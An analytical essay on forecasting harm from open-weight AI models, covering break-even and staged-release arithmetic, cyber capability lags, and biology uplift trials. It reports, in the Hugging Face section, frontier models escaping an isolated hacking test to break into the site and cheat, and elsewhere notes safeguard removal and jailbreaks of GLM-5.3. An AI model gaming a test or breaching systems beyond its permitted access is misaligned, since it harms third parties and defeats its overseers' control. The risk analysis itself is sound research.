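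Some analysts doubt that any set of past cases is enough for a forecast. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophe scenarios and combining them with quantitative analysis. This approach has a precedent in insurance, where the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks.

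Scenarios help identify harms that are missing from the historical record and estimate how severe they would be, but they are a weaker basis for estimating how likely those harms are. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely when it is described in detail, although adding details can't make it more likely. Also, if an insurer sets a price for covering an attack that never happens, events don't show whether the price was right.

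### Adjusting the rate

Forecasters can adjust a base rate by splitting it into parts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the expected harm from terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the successful attacks are. If a model doubled the number of attempts, tripled the success rate and left severity unchanged, expected harm would rise sixfold. Better defences would reduce one or more of these factors.

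The paper uses phrases such as "likely or probable" instead of numbers. These phrases show how confident its assessors are that a factor will rise, but not how large the rise will be. Increases of 2% and 2,000% could both be "likely", so a reader can't use the phrase to decide whether a release is worthwhile.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimates the risk with a simple model that combines historical cases, expert judgment and base rates. Under the model's assumptions, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

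That is almost a sevenfold increase, and it depends on both assumptions. An advantage of this approach is that a critic can dispute either assumption and recalculate. But the result can seem more precise than it is, because errors multiply too. If the estimates for attempts and success could each be twice or half the true value, their product could be four times too high or too low. Forecasters should also check that they haven't counted the same change twice. For example, a model that makes success more likely may also attract more attempts, and an estimate of success based on today's attackers won't apply to the less able people who join them.

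### Stating the forecast: the October 2026 predictions

In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others offer nine predictions about the first major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. They call the predictions falsifiable and limit them to cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Few people in the older disputes made predictions that were as easy to check.

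In the interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined the event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds match some of those in recent AI laws, so officials may have to judge whether an incident meets them anyway.

The terms "AI-enabled" and "terrorism" need clearer definitions. Boko Haram has often killed more than 50 people in an attack. If "AI-enabled" means only that the attackers used AI at some stage, one of those attacks might already qualify under the definition in the interview, so a scorer must always apply the restriction to cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would exclude it. A stricter definition, that the attack would have failed without AI, is closer to what most readers will assume, but it is very hard to establish that an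 attack meets it. "Terrorism" is especially hard to apply to cyberattacks. NotPetya did far more than $1 billion in damage, but Western governments blamed a state's armed forces, and most ransomware gangs want money.

In the same interview, Casper predicted that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He specified an event but, in that interview, no deadline. The prediction is also too easy to satisfy. Every model is either open or closed, so the main outcome it excludes is an attack with a well-protected closed model, and after such an attack almost everyone would describe the failed safeguards as poor.

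A repaired version might read as follows.

- *Event:* by the end of 2029, a cyber, biological or chemical attack by a non-state group with a political or religious aim passes one of the two thresholds.
- *Role of AI:* a court or official inquiry finds that an AI model gave the attackers substantial help with a step they had failed at or could not do.
- *Forecast:* the chance of such an attack is *x*%, and if it happens, the chance that the model was open-weight is *y*%.
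- *If the evidence is unclear:* a panel named in advance decides by the end of 2031.

If forecasters give separate numbers for *x* and *y*, a scorer can tell who was right about the danger and who was right about its source. The forecast for *y* can be scored only if an attack occurs. Even then, the evidence may be lopsided, because a company that runs a closed model has records of what its customers asked, while investigators might never learn about a model that ran on a destroyed laptop.

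All nine predictions concern one attack, so a single event would decide all of them, and they will remain untested if it never happens. Getting seven of them right would show much less skill than getting seven of nine unrelated forecasts right. Adding forecasts of smaller and more frequent events, such as how many criminal cases each year mention an open-weight model, would give results sooner.

Other AI forecasts are useful examples to follow. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, asks whether an open-weight model will be the single top-ranked model on a major leaderboard for at least 25% of the days in 2027. The question has an event, a deadline and a test, and FutureSearch names a primary leaderboard. The leaderboard measures ability, not harm, but a forecaster of harm could use the answer.

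The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own predictions in public. Of the ten it made in 2025, it graded two as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. One miss was a prediction that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI shopping agents, which nobody could establish had happened. The report counted as a hit its prediction that a major AI lab would return to publishing frontier models "to win over the current US administration", but its evidence is a list of open releases by several companies, which doesn't establish anyone's motive. The retailer prediction was more precise, which made it easier to fail. Because half the results were partial hits, a stricter or more lenient grader could have produced a very different record. The report has since added explanations of what would count as a hit, including for a prediction that an AI-related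 incident will lead NATO or the United Nations to hold an urgent meeting.

### When release breaks even

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would add a 0.1% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Release breaks even if its benefits are worth 1,000 lives. If the benefits are medical, it has to save 1,000 people whom a hosted version of the same model would not have saved. Comparing lives with other benefits requires a dollar value per life. GovAI treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or about $8.3 million per death, which is somewhat below the values US agencies use. At that value, the benefits of publishing the weights must exceed $8.3 billion for release to be worthwhile.

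The answer is only as reliable as the 0.1% estimate, and the historical record is far too small to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01% or 1%, which would put the break-even point at $830 million and $83 billion respectively. A forecaster who is unsure should average the probabilities, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance to 0.01%, a 40% chance to 0.1% and a 10% chance to 1%. The average is 0.145%, or 1,450 expected deaths, and more than two-thirds of those deaths come from the 1% figure, which the forecaster thinks is least likely. Using only the most likely figure, 0.01%, would give 100 expected deaths, which is far too low.

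The common argument that a rival will soon publish something equivalent supports release less than it seems to, because it reduces the benefits of the release as well as the harm. Suppose the risk and the benefits are both spread evenly over ten years, and an equivalent model will appear in three months. The release is then responsible for only 2.5% of the risk, or 25 expected deaths, and only 2.5% of the benefits. Both shrink by the same proportion, so a release that was not worthwhile before is still not worthwhile. The argument succeeds only if the rival's model would be more dangerous or less useful, or if being first matters for some other reason. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to set the argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, but a forecaster can't set it aside because it affects the marginal harm.

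An estimate of expected deaths also leaves out who gains and who loses. A developer may receive much of the benefit while strangers bear nearly all the risk, so the developer will favour release too often. A company that gains little from openness may instead withhold a model whose release would help many other people.

### Why irreversibility favours staged release

A developer who can't undo a decision has a reason to wait for information that might change it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it adds a 1% chance of a million deaths. Otherwise, publishing it adds no risk. The expected loss is again 1,000 deaths, valued at $8.3 billion. If the benefits of publishing are worth $10 billion, publishing immediately has a net value of about $1.7 billion.

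Now suppose the developer first offers the model as a hosted service for six months, which loses $0.5 billion of the benefits. If the model is dangerous, there is a 60% chance that the developer finds out in that time and keeps the weights private. There is then a 94% chance of publishing and receiving $9.5 billion, and a 4% chance of having published a dangerous model, at an expected cost of $83 billion. The plan is worth

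0.94 × 9.5 − 0.04 × 83.3 ≈ 5.6

or $5.6 billion, more than three times as much as immediate release. With these figures, waiting is better as long as the chance of discovering the danger is above about 7%.

The example favors waiting in some ways. It assumes that the hosted stage is safe and raises no false alarms, that no rival takes the market meanwhile, and that the delay can reveal something. OpenAI learned little about serious misuse during GPT-2's staged release, and someone planning a biological attack would be unlikely to reveal it within six months. Active testing may reveal more than watching customers, provided the testers also examine altered versions of the model. Casper says in a talk that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, has about 7,000 that people have deliberately stripped of safeguards. Casper adds that careful choice of training data can make safeguards about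 ten times harder to remove, but that determined users can still remove them.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a developer can also publish in stages, from basic results through code to trained models and easy-to-use tools, and can put extra effort into defensive tools and release those first. This makes a delay useful even if no new danger comes to light.

### Restriction after the weights are public

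A commentary in Tech Policy Press quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban on published models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, since "bad actors abroad would simply download them". The commentary replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument. The comparison is fair for casual users, whom even a small obstacle may deter. It is weaker for determined attackers, because smugglers have to physically move each gun, while anyone can copy a file for almost nothing.

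Restrictions can still affect how people use a published model. Governments can require websites to stop distributing it and companies to stop offering it as a service. The largest models also need expensive servers, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company that can check its customers. Access to these servers is one kind of chokepoint, and Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments choose the right chokepoints. But developers often use large models to train smaller ones that run on ordinary computers, so controlling access to servers becomes less effective over time.

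Restricting one country's models has less effect when other countries publish theirs. The day after the Commerce Department's directive on Anthropic's two models in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could use it across borders, according to a commentary in Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the directive, so the substitute already existed when the department acted. It was weaker, though. FutureSearch placed it nine points below Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 on a leading index.

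*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says nobody could use Anthropic's models for 18 days. It argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and made American AI look unreliable. Those are real drawbacks, though 18 days is too short to measure a lasting change in what customers buy. The institute's forecast that such restrictions will push users towards Chinese models needs a number and a deadline as much as any warning does. For example, it could state what share of downloads or business use Chinese models will have by the end of 2027, with and without further restrictions.

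Other protections don't depend on who has the model. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a suspicious customer whether the customer's instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook, and an installed patch stops an exploit whether a person or a model wrote it. A government that expects dangerous weights to become public within a year can use that year to strengthen these protections, even if it can't prevent the release.

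## Cyberattacks with open-weight models: a worked forecast

A forecast of cyberattacks with open-weight models can start with the models' abilities, because researchers can test those before anyone commits a crime. The most useful measurement is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a closed model shows a worrying ability.

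### The capability lag in hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an estimate of this lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the eight hardest suit specialists with at least ten years' experience. The second is a simulated company network, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

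AISI measured the lag by matching an open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and comparing their release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That gives a lag of four to seven months. The open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

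Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was less capable. An attacker who can tolerate many failures may care more about price than having the best model.

AISI trusts the seven-month figure less than the four-month one because it had few simulated networks. Those networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. But the testers made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and probably underestimated them slightly. They also warned that the lag might not hold for the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

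The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which puts the model's hacking ability on par with Opus 4.6's, a lag of four months. But GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models on ExploitBench, which tests how powerful an exploit a model can build for a known browser flaw. It scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-building tasks.

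### Whether an open-weight model matched Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but, under a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access was the model's ability to build complete exploits, which concerned the company more than the model's ability to find flaws.

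Adding the lag of four to seven months to April gives a prediction that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. There is a case for a later date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. The four-to-seven-month lag came from comparisons with earlier models that were closer to that trend. If open-weight models had kept following the trend, they would have needed about seven more months and matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

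No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by late July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was stronger than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. On ExploitBench, it built no exploits of the most serious kind in 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

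Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The table compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos. The second and third Mythos figures are for the Preview version.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working attack, in Anthropic's tests | 12% | 14% |
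| ExploitBench | 54% (tested by Z.ai) | 57% (tested by CAISI) |
| Runs that completed a multi-stage attack, in Irregular's scenarios | At most 23% | 29% |

The figures in the first row come from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). They support the conclusion in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

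The ExploitBench comparison is less reliable because two organisations ran the tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5, which scored 78%. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so CAISI's 57% may understate Mythos Preview's ability. Anthropic and Z.ai also have reasons to rate GLM-5.3 highly. Anthropic sells closed models and has argued that such abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands, while Z.ai wants customers.

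Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, is more independent of that rivalry. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. If each scenario had the same number of runs, at most 3/13 of all runs (23%) succeeded. Epoch AI gives 29% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, though the scenarios may have changed between the two tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test.

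Irregular separately tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Scores on familiar code may therefore exaggerate what a model can do with unfamiliar code. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

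Estimates of GLM-5.3's overall lag also differ. AsiaOne reports the US government's estimate as about four months. Four months before GLM-5.3's August launch is April, the month of Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index to estimate a lag of six to seven months, which goes back to January or February, before Mythos Preview. But in late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the same result as the level of the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which would be late March or April.

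The prediction was therefore right, or very nearly right, about building exploits, and that part came true in the first month of the window. It seems to have been too early about long attacks with many stages. Since "match" could refer to either kind of work, a single verdict should probably be "partly right".

### How the April warnings have fared

People who warned about Mythos made claims about both its ability and the harm it could do. On ability, Epoch AI found a real jump in building exploits but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so part of the increase probably came from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found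 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The warnings about harm are harder to score. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said in April that if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, it would be "an actual disaster". In a later piece, *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%. Anthropic also wrote in April that similar abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". The first forecast was right, but the second is too vague to score.

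The most useful reassurance came from Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects blog and defends open models. In April, he admitted in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open-weight Mythos was a more difficult case than earlier alarms. Months later, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, he wrote that releasing Mythos openly in April would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in risk.

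Researchers then disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the forecast but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures are weak evidence for either side, because finding a flaw doesn't mean anyone has used it, and we would also expect a rush of disclosures if defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. In mid-September Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in attacks on undisclosed flaws and guessed that criminals were still doing well enough with old ones.

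GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect test of whether an open release in April would have caused harm. By the time its weights came out, Glasswing's members had spent more than four months looking for flaws and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000. If fixing those flaws prevented attacks, the restriction is partly responsible for the lack of a disaster in September.

Patches may also protect people less than they used to. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits from published Firefox fixes before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per exploit. At that price, the earlier example's attack on mostly patched computers would be profitable even though it could earn only $5,000.

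### State-linked hackers and DeepSeek

The clearest report of attackers using open-weight models came in August 2026 from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI to do routine work and write malicious software. TeamT5 could not always identify the model used, but said that DeepSeek's models were popular because they performed well and were easy to customise.

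This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) gives two points of comparison. Taiwan's security bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, an increase of about 10%. A Chinese contractor whose websites US authorities seized in August had been scanning targets on a large scale since 2018, long before AI agents could do such work.

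Suppose that one group's attacks rose from 100 a month to 200, and would have risen to 110 without AI. AI would then account for 90 of the extra attacks. If the group could have carried out 60 of those with a hosted closed model, open-weight models would account for only 30. The 60 is invented, but some such number must be subtracted, because Chinese state hackers had already used Claude, a closed model, in the spying campaign of 2025. The result would also be a poor measure of damage, because it counts attempts. Twice as many attempts may produce far less than twice as many successful break-ins, especially if the extra targets are well defended.

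CEPA, a Washington think tank, has published an argument that the marginal harm from such groups is small, because the major intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years. This is plausible for breaking into a particular target. But even a skilled agency has limited staff, and TeamT5's finding is about how much the groups did, so AI may have helped them most by saving labour. The argument also doesn't cover criminal gangs, which have fewer specialists.

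The findings also don't establish how much of the misuse depended on downloading the weights. DeepSeek publishes weights but also runs a hosted service. A group that customised a model was probably running its own copy, while a group that used DeepSeek's service could have done so even if the company had never published the weights. The difference matters less than it would for an American company, because a hosted service protects outsiders only if its operator looks for misuse and acts on it, and Kang Lee points out that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their products.

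Saxe had warned in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private use was the main danger, so a weaker model that criminals can run unobserved matters more than a stronger one that its developer controls. TeamT5's report partly supports this, because the hackers increased their attacks with models well below the frontier. It can't show that privacy was the reason, since the models were also cheap and had weak safeguards.

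Another case from the same summer shows how hard it is to identify the model used in an attack. In July, attackers used up to eight AI agents against Taiwanese government systems for four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, could not determine which model they used. The attackers built their tool from open-source software for running agents, but that software also works with closed models, so we should not count this as an attack with open weights.

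### The Hugging Face breach

Also in July, closed models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, in an environment meant to isolate them. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and gained access to secret information there that they could use to cheat. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". GLM-5.2, an open-weight model then about a month old, helped Hugging Face contain it.

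The breach counts against the forecast that keeping weights private will keep a model's hacking under its developer's control. OpenAI had published nothing, and no criminal was involved. The laboratory accidents in biology didn't depend on publication either.

Hugging Face's response to the breach also counts against any forecast that open-weight models would help only attackers. An organisation can run such a model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send sensitive records to another company during an emergency. Weak safeguards can also help defenders, because a strict hosted model may refuse a request to analyse an attack if it looks like a request to carry one out. The size of the benefit is unclear, though, since Hugging Face might have contained the breach with other tools.

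People who dismissed the warnings about AI hacking as hype also forecast badly. One of the best reasons for doubt was that models had succeeded mainly in simulated networks without defenders, but the Hugging Face case involved a real company with defences. The models used there were stronger than any open-weight model of the time, but if open-weight models keep catching up after a lag, similar ability will become available to download.

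The aftermath also favours closed models. OpenAI named its own models as the source about a week after Hugging Face first announced the breach. Someone running a downloaded model privately could have kept quiet.

This incident is a reason to include accidents with closed models when estimating the harm that would occur without a release, though one incident can't show whether open-weight or closed models are more dangerous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may be right, but he gave no number or deadline, and a comparison of open-weight and closed models should include what OpenAI's own models had done a few weeks earlier.

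### A forecast for 2027

The forecast below starts from the number of large attacks rather than from two base rates in the record, 27% for disputes over everyday harm and 75% for leaked tools that automate an attack. Neither rate measures the chance of a particular kind of attack within one year.

- *Event:* a cyberattack that begins in 2027 causes at least $100 million in losses, according to the victim's accounts or a government estimate.
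- *Role of open weights:* a government, a court document or a published investigation by the victim or a company it hired names an open-weight model, or an altered version of one, that did a substantial part of the technical work. Translating messages or writing ransom notes doesn't count.
- *Deadline for evidence:* 30 June 2028.
- *If the evidence is unclear:* three security specialists, named before 2027 begins, decide by majority vote.
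- *Forecast:* 30%, with a plausible range of 10% to 55%.

At least three attacks in 2025 each caused more than $100 million in losses: the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the attacks on the British companies Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover. Six such attacks in 2027 is a reasonable guess, allowing for less famous cases and some growth.

The next number is the share of those attacks in which an open-weight model does a substantial part of the technical work. A guess of 30% reflects TeamT5's findings, the low price of these models and their weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The guess isn't higher because the best closed models are still more capable, and many large attacks succeed through stolen passwords or deceived employees, for which attackers hardly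 need a model.

The last number is the chance that investigators identify the model and say so in public. Dream's experience suggests that this is low, and 20% may even be generous. Each large attack then has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% chance of qualifying, and the chance that at least one of six does is

1 − (1 − 0.06)⁶ ≈ 0.31

A 2% chance for each attack would give an answer of 11%, and a 12% chance would give 54%. The stated range comes from these two answers.

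Attackers will probably have better models available during the year. GPT-6 Astra was in use by October 2026, so if the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between February and May 2027, or sooner. The lag may be shortening. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, though this measured general ability rather than hacking.

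Defenders will improve too, and they can use the same models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended publishing GLM-5.3 by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools. Before GLM-5.3 came out, the number of flaws that attackers were known to be using had grown only slowly. The forecast therefore assumes only moderate growth in large attacks.

If officials begin to name open-weight models in reports on smaller attacks early in 2027, the chance of identification might rise from 20% to 40%, which would raise the forecast to about 54%. If investigators find that serious attackers mostly use closed models through stolen or false accounts, the share using open weights might be 10%, which would lower the forecast to 11%. If open-weight models repeatedly beat active defenders in a test, that would be a reason to expect more large attacks. Chinese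 refusals to license new open releases would matter less for 2027, because attackers can keep using the copies of GLM-5.3 they already have.

A qualifying attack would be stronger evidence about how widely attackers use open weights than the absence of one. Suppose the true share of large attacks using open weights is either 10% or 60%, and the other guesses are correct. A qualifying attack would then be nearly five times as likely under the higher share (54% against 11%), so it would be fairly strong evidence of widespread use. The absence of one would be less than twice as likely under the lower share (89% against 46%), because investigators will often fail to identify the model.

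Even a qualifying attack would not show how much harm a particular release had added. If the attackers used a model published in March 2027, a scorer would still have to judge whether GLM-5.3 could have done the same work. A developer deciding whether to publish a slightly better model should therefore use a figure much lower than 30% for the harm its own release would add.

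## Biological weapons and open-weight models: a worked forecast

The cyberattack forecast began with a count of past cases. No one is known to have started an epidemic with an AI model's help, so a forecast of biological attacks has to rely instead on experiments with harmless tasks and on surveys of people who study the danger.

### The warning of 2023

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about released weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people in the Boston area, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to pretend to be terrorists and find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version almost always refused, but an outside developer had altered the other, for about $200, so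 that it would answer. None of the participants learned everything they needed, though one came close. Gopal and colleagues thought existing models were arguably still safe enough to release but that future ones would not be, though they didn't say when that would change.

Critics objected that nobody had tried the same exercise with only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show what the model had added. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay, describes a similar gap in the wider literature. It examines a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models, and concludes that the paper's evidence on biological weapons consisted of a single experiment without a control group and statements by Anthropic that outsiders couldn't check.

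Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argued that the model helped people judge quickly whether a plan was feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. They did not claim that it revealed anything unavailable elsewhere. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but they could have tested part of it by using a comparison group to measure how much time the model saved. They later accepted that their experiment did not show that existing open models increased the risk. The experiment did show that a model's refusals give little protection once its weights are public.

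### Trials with a comparison group

RAND published the missing comparison in January 2024. Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked 12 teams of three people to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts judged the plans and found no significant difference. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The models also refused some requests, which an altered open-weight model would not do.

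OpenAI ran a larger test that month with 50 biologists and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. The biggest average gain in accuracy, 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists, wasn't statistically significant.

Models from 2025 helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (LLM stands for large language model), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than novices using them.

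Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If hosted models' safeguards stop so few people, publishing the weights of a similar model adds less harm than it would if the safeguards worked well.

### Novices in the laboratory

High scores on written tests may not translate into practical skill. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

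*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this, a trial by the non-profit Active Site. In summer 2025, researchers randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks they worked alone on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

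The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed it more often than not. People with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The result is evidence against a very large benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

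The trial also provides little evidence about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that in one task only 29 people with models had used both the right materials and the right method, and that the models had often given bad advice. The original analysis had suggested that 56 had chosen suitable materials and only 12 had succeeded, so a lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped the rest. Counting only the 29 raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been abler than the others, so 41% could be too high for novices in general. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could show more benefit.

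Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity group SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people rely too much on attackers' inexperience, and call this reliance a weak security strategy. One of the three also co-wrote the reanalysis. However, the trial made the work easier in other ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or hide what they were doing.

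The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who may be more dangerous with a model's help than novices. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. None of their plans was fully workable.

### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of harm

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how AI would change the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

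The experts also considered a world in which AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus. They put the yearly risk in that world at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if governments and companies took several precautions. Developers would have to keep the weights of the most capable models private and make their safeguards harder to get around, and DNA makers would have to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes all of these precautions, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction would remain if developers published the weights.

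Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the test and found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports the safeguards result as the more encouraging finding.

A second survey found that forecasters overestimated AI rather than underestimating it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial. Most expected the models to help far more than they did.

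| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will a model match a top team of virologists on a written test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| How many novices will complete the laboratory tasks with only the internet? | 12% | 6.6% |
| How many will complete them with models as well? | 27% | 5.2% |

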